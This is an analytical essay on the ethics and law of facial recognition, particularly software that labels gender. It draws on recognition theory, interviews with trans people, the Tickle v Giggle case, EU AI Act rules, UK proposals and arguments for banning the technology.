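In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others see them. In older societies, a person's identity was largely settled by ranks that everybody took for granted. People now expect to find an identity of their own, which others can refuse to accept. Someone whose society keeps showing her "a confining or demeaning or contemptible picture" of herself may come to believe it. Taylor calls recognition a "vital human need" and more than a courtesy.

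The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* explains that many philosophers distinguish recognising a person from identifying her. Identifying someone means establishing who or what she is, and recognising her also involves valuing her for it. A camera could therefore identify everyone in a group correctly without recognising them in this sense.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth describes three kinds of recognition. Love and care give a person self-confidence, equal rights give her self-respect, and society's esteem for her particular qualities and achievements gives her self-esteem.

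*The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology* (Waelen, 2022) applies both theories to face software. When a matcher regularly fails darker-skinned people and its owner uses it anyway, the owner treats them as less important than everyone else, which threatens their self-respect. When a classifier gets someone's traits wrong, the error threatens their self-esteem. Waelen also describes a kind of misrecognition that occurs even when the software works as intended, because its categories leave out how some people understand themselves. In her example, a shop's camera labels a non-binary customer female, and a screen then advertises discounted dresses to them.

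The case of the woman at the gym could fit either of the last two descriptions, and she would see the same greeting in both. The software has malfunctioned if the developers meant it to label trans women female, but it has worked as designed if they trained it to reproduce strangers' guesses from photos and most strangers would guess "male".

Taylor's theory does not fit a gym turnstile neatly. In his account, mainly parents, partners and friends shape a person's identity, and a gym's screen has no such place in anyone's life. His argument works better when screens across a whole society all make the same mistake. Waelen accepts that the harm is probably worst when it is repeated, though she thinks a single "gorilla" label could damage someone's self-esteem. She also concedes that researchers would have to test whether misrecognition by software harms people's development as misrecognition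 by humans does.

### Fraser: a matter of status, not feelings

Mislabelling the woman seems wrong even if she laughs at the screen and goes for her swim. If the wrong consisted in damage to her sense of herself, nothing wrong would have happened, and the case against the gym would depend on how easily its members are hurt.

In *Rethinking Recognition*, Nancy Fraser (2000) defines misrecognition as a matter of social status. People are misrecognised, in her view, when institutional norms prevent them from taking part in social life as equals. Her examples include marriage laws that excluded same-sex couples and police profiling that treats Black people as dangerous. By this definition, a gay couple under such a marriage law suffered an injustice even if they never felt ashamed.

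The rule that opens the gym's turnstile is based on an assumption about how women's faces look. Most members never notice it, but the trans woman has to wonder on every visit whether she will be let in, and she may ask a friend to come along in case there is trouble. Her membership is therefore on worse terms than the others', whether or not this upsets her.

Fraser's approach also allows more than one remedy. To fix unequal marriage laws, she considers both extending marriage to same-sex couples and separating benefits such as health insurance from marriage. Similarly, the gym could get software that recognises more women, or let members in with a card.

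The drawback of Fraser's definition of misrecognition is that it covers only institutional patterns. If an art installation calls a woman "sir" once and she never sees it again, her status is unchanged, so Fraser would not call it misrecognition, even though the woman can have a reason to mind.

### Who gets to decide

A further complaint is that labelling the woman's gender with someone else's software, without her asking, disregarded her autonomy. This would still apply if the screen had correctly displayed "Welcome, madam", because she would still have had no say in the label. Waelen makes a related point about the customer in the shop, who might have told a human assistant what they were looking for if the screen hadn't already displayed an assumption.

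Taken literally, a right to decide how others describe you is far too broad, since everyone forms impressions of strangers without permission. Fraser argues against understanding a group only in its own terms, because no one could then challenge its account of itself. Taylor likewise thinks that people work out who they are in dialogue, sometimes by arguing with those who see them differently.

But a dialogue needs a chance to reply, and the woman has none at the turnstile. The defensible complaint is therefore the narrower one that she should have a say before an institution acts on its guess, even though she can't control what people think of her.

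### What trans people said

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), interviewed 13 trans people by phone, including non-binary people and three who worked in technology. All expected misgendering by software to do harm, but disagreed about how it would compare with misgendering by a person.

| Compared with a person's mistake | Participants | Main reasons |
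|---|---|---|
| Worse | 7 | It adds to what they already endure; it seems objective; they can't correct it |
| The same | 3 | People designed the software, so it is as subjective as they are |
| Better | 3 | It shows a flaw in the design; there is less intention behind it |

One man in the first group said that a machine's label would feel like "a more precise mathematical analysis of me" than a stranger's uncertain glance. A trans woman who worked in technology said she would just think, "Oh, this machine is stupid". The same error could therefore hurt one person's sense of self but not another's, which supports Fraser's decision not to define the wrong by the injury it causes.

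Several participants called the technology non-consensual. One had heard of an advertising billboard that crashed and revealed a program estimating the age and gender of passers-by. Another said he chose the angle of his jaw in online photos to look more masculine, and a camera in a shop would take away that control. None of the 13 could think of a benefit to the people the software would label.

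These answers are about imagined situations, because no participant had knowingly been through gender recognition of this kind. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook groups, personal contacts and leaflets in community centres, so seven out of 13 is not an estimate for trans people in general, and the reasons participants gave are more useful than the numbers.

Later research has studied people who use real systems, including screen-reader users and people with facial differences, but it has not examined misgendering by an automated gate. Waelen's argument needs evidence that years of mislabelling wear down a person's self-respect, which a one-off interview or survey can't provide.

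The nearest evidence concerns misgendering by people, not software. Hamidi and colleagues cite a US survey in which 41 per cent of trans respondents, and 56 per cent of those regularly misgendered at work, had attempted suicide. Coworkers who misgender someone may also mistreat them in other ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of misgendering.

### When the label is right

A correct label can do more damage than a wrong one. Suppose the gym's software compares faces with old records and correctly shows the receptionist that the new member is trans. If the receptionist gossips, the member could lose her job or be attacked. One participant in Hamidi and colleagues' study worried about these consequences of being outed, and another feared that opponents of trans rights would use such software to find and track trans people.

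A wrong label can also out someone. When a screen displays "Welcome, sir" to a woman, the people queuing behind her may work out that she is trans, which she might have chosen not to tell them.

Other groups face similar risks. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, mention the danger that authorities could use software that predicts sexual orientation to monitor people it labels gay or lesbian. Such software is often wrong, as the dating-photo studies showed, but police in a country that punishes homosexuality might still act on its labels.

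Chinese companies have marketed software to police that picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state has detained in large numbers. A man wrongly flagged as Uyghur may be able to clear up the mistake by showing his identity card, but a Uyghur man's card would only confirm the label. His complaint is that the police treat being Uyghur as grounds for suspicion, which is the kind of institutional norm Fraser had in mind when she described racial profiling. In the terms of recognition theory, the police use a correct identification to deny him recognition as an equal citizen.

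### "The machine didn't mean it"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that institutions can disrespect people, because institutions express the attitudes of those who design them or keep them going. On this view, the gym can disrespect trans women even though its software has no opinion of them, because people decided to give the software two classes and link them to a turnstile.

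This reply doesn't cover every error. If low sun on the camera makes the software label everyone male for an hour, the labels don't express anyone's attitude. But if the woman complains for a year and the gym's managers leave the system as it is, the mislabelling then reflects how little her membership matters to them.

According to Equality Australia, the judges in Tickle's case held that, under Australian law, a business can discriminate against a trans person without knowing that she is trans. It was enough that Giggle acted on a perception that Tickle looked male. Otherwise, a business could avoid liability by claiming ignorance, and trans people would have to out themselves to get the law's protection.

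Intent still matters. A guard who knows that the woman is trans and calls her "sir" to humiliate her does something worse than the screen does, though the screen's lack of malice doesn't excuse the gym. The damages in Tickle's case make a similar distinction. Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, a law firm's guide to the ruling, divides them into A$12,000 for the discrimination itself and A$8,000 for aggravating conduct. Equality Australia says the A$8,000 reflected Grover's behaviour during the case and in public commentary, including repeated misgendering.

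### "People make the same mistake every day"

Receptionists misgender people too, so anyone who thinks misgendering by software is worse has to explain why. Four plausible reasons are its scale, its repetition, the authority given to software and the lack of an appeal.

A woman whom one receptionist mistakes for a man and turns away may be let in on another shift or at another gym. But if a hundred gyms buy the same gender classification software, she gets the same result at all of them. This holds only where one product dominates, because commercial gender classifiers have often disagreed about the same photo, and a gym with a different supplier might let her in.

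Software also tends to make its errors on the same people, because each person's face is much the same at every visit. A receptionist who made a mistake about a woman on Monday would probably remember her by Friday. Suppose the software is wrong on 10 per cent of trans women's visits, and each woman visits 100 times a year. If the errors fell at random, each woman would be mislabelled about ten times. In the extreme case, one woman in ten would be mislabelled on all 100 visits and the others never.

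The argument about repeated mistakes is weaker when the software replaces people who made more of them. If the old receptionists misjudged trans women on 20 per cent of visits and never learned, the software has halved the number of mistakes. Both the women it still misjudges and those the receptionists used to turn away have reason to complain.

Seven of the 13 people interviewed thought a machine's error would be worse than a person's, several of them because computers seem objective. Others didn't see the machine as an authority. When the system at a turnstile mislabels a woman, it matters more whether the receptionist believes her or the screen.

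The lack of an appeal seems the most important difference, since a turnstile can't apologise for a mistake as a person can. But in Tickle's case, Giggle had set its software to err on the side of letting people in, and a person, probably Grover herself, shut her out. According to Sprintlaw, Tickle then used the app's contact form, sent eight emails, missed a call from Grover and tried to ring back, but never got her access restored. A business can leave a customer without an appeal whether or not it uses software. And a turnstile is much less objectionable if it has a button that calls someone who can open it and usually does.

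### "What she doesn't know can't hurt her"

People never find out about many of the labels that systems give them. Suppose a shop's camera labels the same woman as male, adds one to a count of male visitors and deletes the image within a second. She never learns of the label, and nobody treats her differently.

This objection defeats most of the complaints. The woman has lost nothing, nobody has seen a demeaning picture of her, and her standing among other customers is unchanged. Waelen notes that some philosophers think a person can be misrecognised without being aware of it, but Waelen's own test is the effect on the person's development, and here there is none. The complaint about autonomy remains, because the shop measured her face without asking, but it would apply just as much if the label had been right.

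The objection covers fewer cases than it seems to, though. The passers-by at the billboard only learned of their labels when it crashed. A shop that keeps the labels can also use them later to choose which offers to send. And labels that are harmless individually can be harmful when added up. If 100 of 10,000 visitors are non-binary, the shop's report will show none. The manager may then decide that nobody wants a changing room that isn't marked for men or women. That decision harms each non-binary customer, even though they never saw a label.

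### What better accuracy would change

The table shows what would happen to each complaint if the gym's software labelled every woman female and every man male.

| Complaint | With perfect male and female labels |
|---|---|
| The turnstile kept her out | Solved for women; non-binary members still depend on a wrong label |
| The greeting demeaned or erased her | Solved for her, but not for non-binary members |
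| It damaged her sense of herself | That cause would be gone, though the categories would still exclude some people |
| She was a member on worse terms | Mostly solved, once she could rely on the software |
| Nobody asked her | Not solved |
| It could expose her as trans | The false greeting would stop, but software built to detect trans people would become more dangerous |

No camera can label everyone's gender correctly, because people with similar faces can have different genders. Making errors rarer helps most women, but it can leave the few who are still mislabelled worse off, because staff are more likely to trust the software. Imagine that in one month women make 10,000 visits to a women-only gym, men try to enter 100 times, and the software labels all the men correctly. If it mislabels women on 5 per cent of their visits, it produces 500 wrong "male" labels and 100 right ones. With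 five out of six "male" labels wrong, the receptionists will soon learn to ignore them.

If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, only ten of the women's visits get the wrong label, though all ten could be by the same woman. Ten out of every 11 "male" labels are now correct, so a receptionist has good reason to trust the screen over a woman who protests.

Waelen and Wieczorek argue that technical fixes for gender bias in AI aren't enough unless people also change how they grant recognition to one another. At the gym, that could start with telling the receptionists to believe the member when what she says differs from what's on the screen.

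## Whether such systems should be built

People who agree about the error rates can still disagree about what to do. Most of the industry wants developers to improve the software and test it on every group. Many lawyers and regulators want to allow some uses and forbid others. Some critics argue that nobody should build certain systems, however accurate they become.

### The case for improving them

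Police in New Delhi used face searches to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Without the software, people would have to do the matching, and they make serious mistakes too. According to the Innocence Project, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about two-thirds of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. But that comparison favours the software only where it replaces a witness, and US police usually use a witness to confirm the software's match.

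The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell facial recognition technology, makes the statistical case for it in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*. The association reports that in NIST's June 2026 tests on US mugshots, each of the 100 leading algorithms was over 99.5 per cent accurate for Black and white men and women. Accuracy was usually lowest for white men.

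These figures show how often the software matched two photos of the same person when the false match rate was about one in a million. Judging by the association's chart, this rate seems to have applied to each group separately. If so, each group in effect had its own threshold, so the comparison couldn't reveal the unequal false match rates that a shared threshold produces.

The association also says that the same 100 algorithms were at least 97.2 per cent accurate for the worst-served of 50 groups, West African women over 65. It doesn't make clear which kind of error this figure counts. NIST often finds the highest false match rates among older women from this region. If the figure counts false matches, 97.2 per cent accuracy means mistaking about one pair of strangers in 36 for the same person.

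The association has a better point about NIST's 2019 results. It says some of the largest gaps arose because some Somali visa applicants had applied under several names, so NIST counted correct matches as false. NIST has since excluded Somalia, but large gaps remain for women from Kenya and Nigeria.

The association argues that competition should close the remaining gaps, because products that work badly for some customers won't sell. This depends on buyers checking for such gaps and acting on what they find. The Home Office received draft findings about Cognitec's unequal error rates in March 2024, but British police forces won't be able to adopt the replacement until 2027.

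### What EU law forbids

US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a face recognition search using a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Better software might not have helped him. The Federation of American Scientists argues that rules on how people use the software can prevent such harm sooner than technical fixes can.

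The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed rules of this kind. Its bans took effect in February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, sets them out.

The EU bans software that categorises individuals by their faces or other biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. A company therefore can't sell a product based on the dating-photo classifier in the EU, whether or not it works.

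Another ban covers software that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend the ban to job applicants. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow, so an employer can't use software to look for burnout. Detecting a driver's fatigue remains legal because fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act.

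Under these guidelines, a call centre can use software to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The distinction exists because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. The scientific objection applies equally to both groups, since a customer's scowl is no better evidence of anger than an employee's.

The Act also bans police from using live cameras to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use them to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

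Some permitted uses count as "high-risk", so suppliers must manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. The table combines the guidelines on bans with the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026).

| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan a street against a watchlist | Banned, with the three exceptions |
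| Police search recorded footage later | Allowed, high-risk |
| A shop scans customers against a list of suspected thieves | Allowed, high-risk |
| A border gate compares a traveller with their passport | Allowed, not high-risk |
| Software infers race from a face | Banned |
| Software sorts people by skin colour | Not banned |
| Software labels a customer's gender or age | Allowed, not high-risk |
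| Software infers an employee's emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Software infers a customer's emotions | Allowed, high-risk |

### What EU law leaves open

Gender labels are the largest omission from the Act's banned list. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 16*, names sex as an example of a biometric category, so lawmakers had gender-labelling software in mind when they left it off the list. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities had asked them to ban biometric categorisation by gender as well as by ethnicity. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the 2026 draft as also exempting gender and age labels for customers from the high-risk rules.

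The women's gym could therefore install its turnstile without breaking the AI Act's bans. It would still have to tell members that the software was categorising them, and comply with data protection and equality law. The list of banned inferences doesn't mention gender identity either, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software designed to pick out trans people.

Race and skin colour are also hard to separate. A nightclub that used software to turn away people with dark skin would be discriminating by race in practice, and equality law should apply, but the Commission's guidelines treat sorting by skin colour as different from inferring race. Lawyers also disagree about the rules on counting customers by ethnicity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats such "attribute estimation" as analysis of a group, which is legal. The Commission's guidelines list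 it as an example of categorising individuals, which makes it illegal if the software infers race.

Whether identification counts as "remote" can depend on where people stand. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, an authority checks everyone entering a fenced public event against a terrorism watchlist. Visitors have to stand in a marked area and face the camera, so the draft says they are "actively involved" and the check isn't remote identification. A visitor who refuses can't go in, and a false match would have the same consequences as one from a street camera.

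Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 left its existing bans in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. They added bans on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse. They also delayed the high-risk rules for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Until then, a shop can use emotion recognition on its customers without the checks that the Act will require.

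Another amendment lets developers of any kind of AI system process sensitive data, such as people's race, if they can't detect or correct bias any other way. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. EU law bans products that infer race, but the ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, so testers can still use racial labels. The law doesn't require developers outside the high-risk category to test for bias.

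### Britain's plan

The UK has no equivalent law. In November 2026 the government promised one after a public consultation. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog will oversee police use and could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The software must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police may use live facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. Shops will get a separate code of practice.

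TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the minister, Sarah Jones, said she wouldn't expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. But the announcement doesn't name any use that the law would ban outright. It also leaves disability out of the bias tests, although the software may fail for people with facial differences. And it doesn't specify how large a gap between groups would fail a test, or at what threshold the gap would be measured, which matters because the same algorithm can look fair at one threshold and biased at another.

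William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how anyone will enforce the rules in shops, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in a code of practice. The government has not yet published the bill.

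Campaigners disagree about whether to copy the EU's model. Liberty, a civil liberties group, wants a similar one with a short list of permitted purposes and independent approval. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch calls the EU's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" and asks the government to halt the rollout. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, proposes a middle course that would let police keep approving routine uses themselves but require outside approval for the most sensitive ones.

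The consultation also asked whether the law should cover "inferential" tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wants the law to apply to any police tool that classifies people or infers something about them. A law limited to identification would still let police label passers-by as angry or Asian without identifying them.

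### The case for not building them

Keyes objects to the purpose of gender recognition. The software treats gender as something a stranger can read from a body, but strangers may be wrong about a trans person's gender. Training on more photos of trans people would improve the network's guesses, but someone else would still be deciding their gender. Keyes therefore recommended alternatives to the technology instead of improvements to it.

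This argument is persuasive for turnstiles and advertising, where a business can ask people or do without the information. It is less persuasive for image descriptions, because a blind user often can't ask a stranger and may want to know what sighted people can see.

Luke Stark argues more broadly in *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) that turning faces into numbers that software can compare and sort encourages people to rank each other by race and gender, whatever the developer intended. He compares the technology to plutonium because he thinks it is toxic by nature and has few uses that justify the danger. He would ban it for almost all practical purposes.

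Stark's comparison of facial recognition to plutonium fits software that sorts a crowd better than it fits a phone that unlocks by face. Plutonium is dangerous to anyone exposed to it, but a phone that compares its owner's face with one stored template doesn't rank anybody, and the owner can use a passcode instead. Stark could reply that phones make people used to face scans and pay for research that police suppliers also use. That would justify some caution about phones, but it is a much weaker objection than the claim that the technology is toxic.

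Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer, wrote *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) in response to calls for more diverse training data. Without denying that the software often failed on Black faces, he objected that police and other powerful institutions would control the improved version, and that they already watched Black people more closely than others. He saw no reason for Black people to help make their own faces easier for the software to recognise, and urged resistance to the technology instead.

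Some digital rights groups apply the same reasoning to everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants to ban police use of face recognition whether or not the software is accurate. Writing for the foundation in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) says officers routinely ignore rules that treat a match as only a lead. If he is right, restricting use may also fail, because the same officers would have to follow the restrictions.

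### Does better accuracy make surveillance worse?

Suppose police scan a million faces a year and get one false alert for every 10,000, or 100 a year. If a better algorithm cuts the rate to one in 50,000, they will get only 20. But if the police respond to the improvement by scanning ten million faces a year, they will get 200, and nine million more people will be scanned.

The Security Industry Association says that better performance is driving adoption. Britain is putting £11 million into tripling its number of face-scanning vans. If that triples the number of faces scanned, the error rate must fall by more than two-thirds for the number of false alerts to fall.

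Some people also object to what police do with correct matches. The Home Office says police used facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or registration rules. The software presumably identified the other 79 correctly. Whether police should have stopped them is a question about police powers that more accurate software would not settle.

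But poor accuracy has not reliably prevented surveillance, and innocent people who resemble someone on a watchlist have been harmed as a result. Fussey and Daragh Murray reported in 2019 that only eight of the 42 matches they examined from the Metropolitan Police's trials were verifiably correct. The force began using the cameras routinely the following year. Rite Aid kept its system for eight years despite its false alarms.

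Hassein's prediction about who would be watched has some support. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 1,000 US cities and found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used the technology. The study can't show how much of the difference came from false matches and how much from correct matches that police pursued unevenly. More accurate software would reduce only the false matches.

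Improving the software and limiting its use are therefore separate decisions, and a government can do both. It could require a lower false positive rate and also cap the number of deployments, so that police couldn't use the improvement to justify scanning more people. Without such a cap, Hassein's objection would still apply, because people who contribute their faces to training data have no control over how anyone uses the software.

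### Do audits improve systems or legitimise them?

The *Gender Shades* audits probably improved the products they named. Microsoft and Face++ removed most of their errors on darker-skinned women, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, still had high error rates. Publicity is a likely reason for this gap, although the companies may have differed in other ways.

Raji and colleagues (2020) warn that an audit can also do harm. A company may fix the task that the auditors tested and neglect the rest of its product. To build a fair test, auditors may collect more photos of the people already most exposed to surveillance. An audit of "male" and "female" labels can make those labels seem acceptable as long as the error rates are equal.

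Officials can use a test to claim more than it found, as happened in Britain. In November 2026 the Home Office described Idemia's algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", although the National Physical Laboratory's result held only at certain settings. Yet campaigners got their best evidence from the laboratory's earlier test of Cognitec's software, which also contributed to the promise of compulsory testing. Without that test, the public would know much less about the risk to Black women.

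Companies and auditors often argue about which settings a test should use. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. The Security Industry Association objects that the ACLU used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, while Amazon recommended 99 per cent for police and reported no false matches at that level. Amazon's test shows what the software can do when a customer follows its advice. The Oregon sheriff's office set no threshold, and the ACLU's test shows what could happen in such cases.

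Auditors don't always want the products they test to stay in use. Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* research, asked Congress in 2019 for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. An audit is less likely to legitimise a bad product if the auditors can report that its labels are invalid or its purpose unacceptable, as well as reporting its error rates. They can't do this under a contract that limits them to error rates by group.

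### What companies withdrew and what came back

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. CNBC reported that the business had earned IBM little. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face matching and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell face recognition to US police until a national law regulated it.

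Google had already replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-tagging service for developers that February, explaining that appearance doesn't reveal gender. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew labels for emotion, gender, age, hair and makeup from its face analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. Existing customers had a year to stop using the labels. Microsoft kept some of these features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

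These decisions show that large companies can sell image software without such labels. Amazon kept its "male" and "female" labels but told customers not to use them to determine anyone's gender identity, so a customer who wanted gender labels could change supplier.

Some of the withdrawn technology has since returned. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a British government contract to build a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which covered only general-purpose products. Meta deleted more than a billion face templates in 2021. In 2024 it began using face recognition again, to detect scam adverts that used celebrities' photos and to help people recover locked accounts. These uses are narrower than Facebook's earlier one, which suggested names for people in users' photos.

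Gender labels have also come back in multimodal models, which write "a man" or "a woman" in ordinary descriptions. A company can switch off gender labels in a face analysis product and still sell a model that makes the same guess.

### What the city bans did

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other agencies from using face recognition. Boston and more than a dozen other places followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

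Police sometimes got around the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for five searches, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had obtained the results of at least 13 searches from a nearby force. These numbers are small, and police could have made many more searches without a ban, but the counts include only the cases that reporters could find in records.

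New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, letting police use it to search for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had also been sending officers live alerts for about two years, which the city's rules didn't allow. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

Police can easily evade a ban on owning face recognition software if they can still receive its results. City councils can close this gap by forbidding police to request or use matches from anyone else, and by making them publish every request. Councils can't easily control state or federal agencies, which run their own searches.

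Nobody has shown clearly how the bans affected crime. The Home Office credits fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months, and says overall crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before. Its announcement gives no figures for similar areas without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. To measure the effect of a ban, a city would likewise need to compare its crime figures with those of similar places that allow the technology.

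### Matching, age checks and labels

Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and developers have become much better at telling which. This makes improvement worthwhile for border gates and phones, where the person usually claims an identity and can use another method if the match fails. People scanned in a street search haven't claimed an identity and can't opt out. Even a perfect matcher would not settle whom the police may look for or how many other people they may scan to find them.

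A person has a true age, but their face shows it only roughly. Whether software should estimate age from faces depends on the alternative. If a law requires websites to keep children out, banning face estimates would force more adults to show identity documents, which some don't have and others don't want to share. A face check can be less intrusive if it allows a wide margin for error and people have another way to prove their age. The same software is much harder to defend when a border officer uses it on a teenager without documents, who has no other way to prove their age and may be sent to live with adults.

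The case for building is weakest for systems that label people's gender or race. A photo can't establish either, and a business that needs to know can usually ask. Testers need these labels to find bias, and some blind users want them in image descriptions, but neither use requires a camera that labels customers at a shop door. EU law follows this reasoning for race, but still allows companies to sell systems that guess gender.
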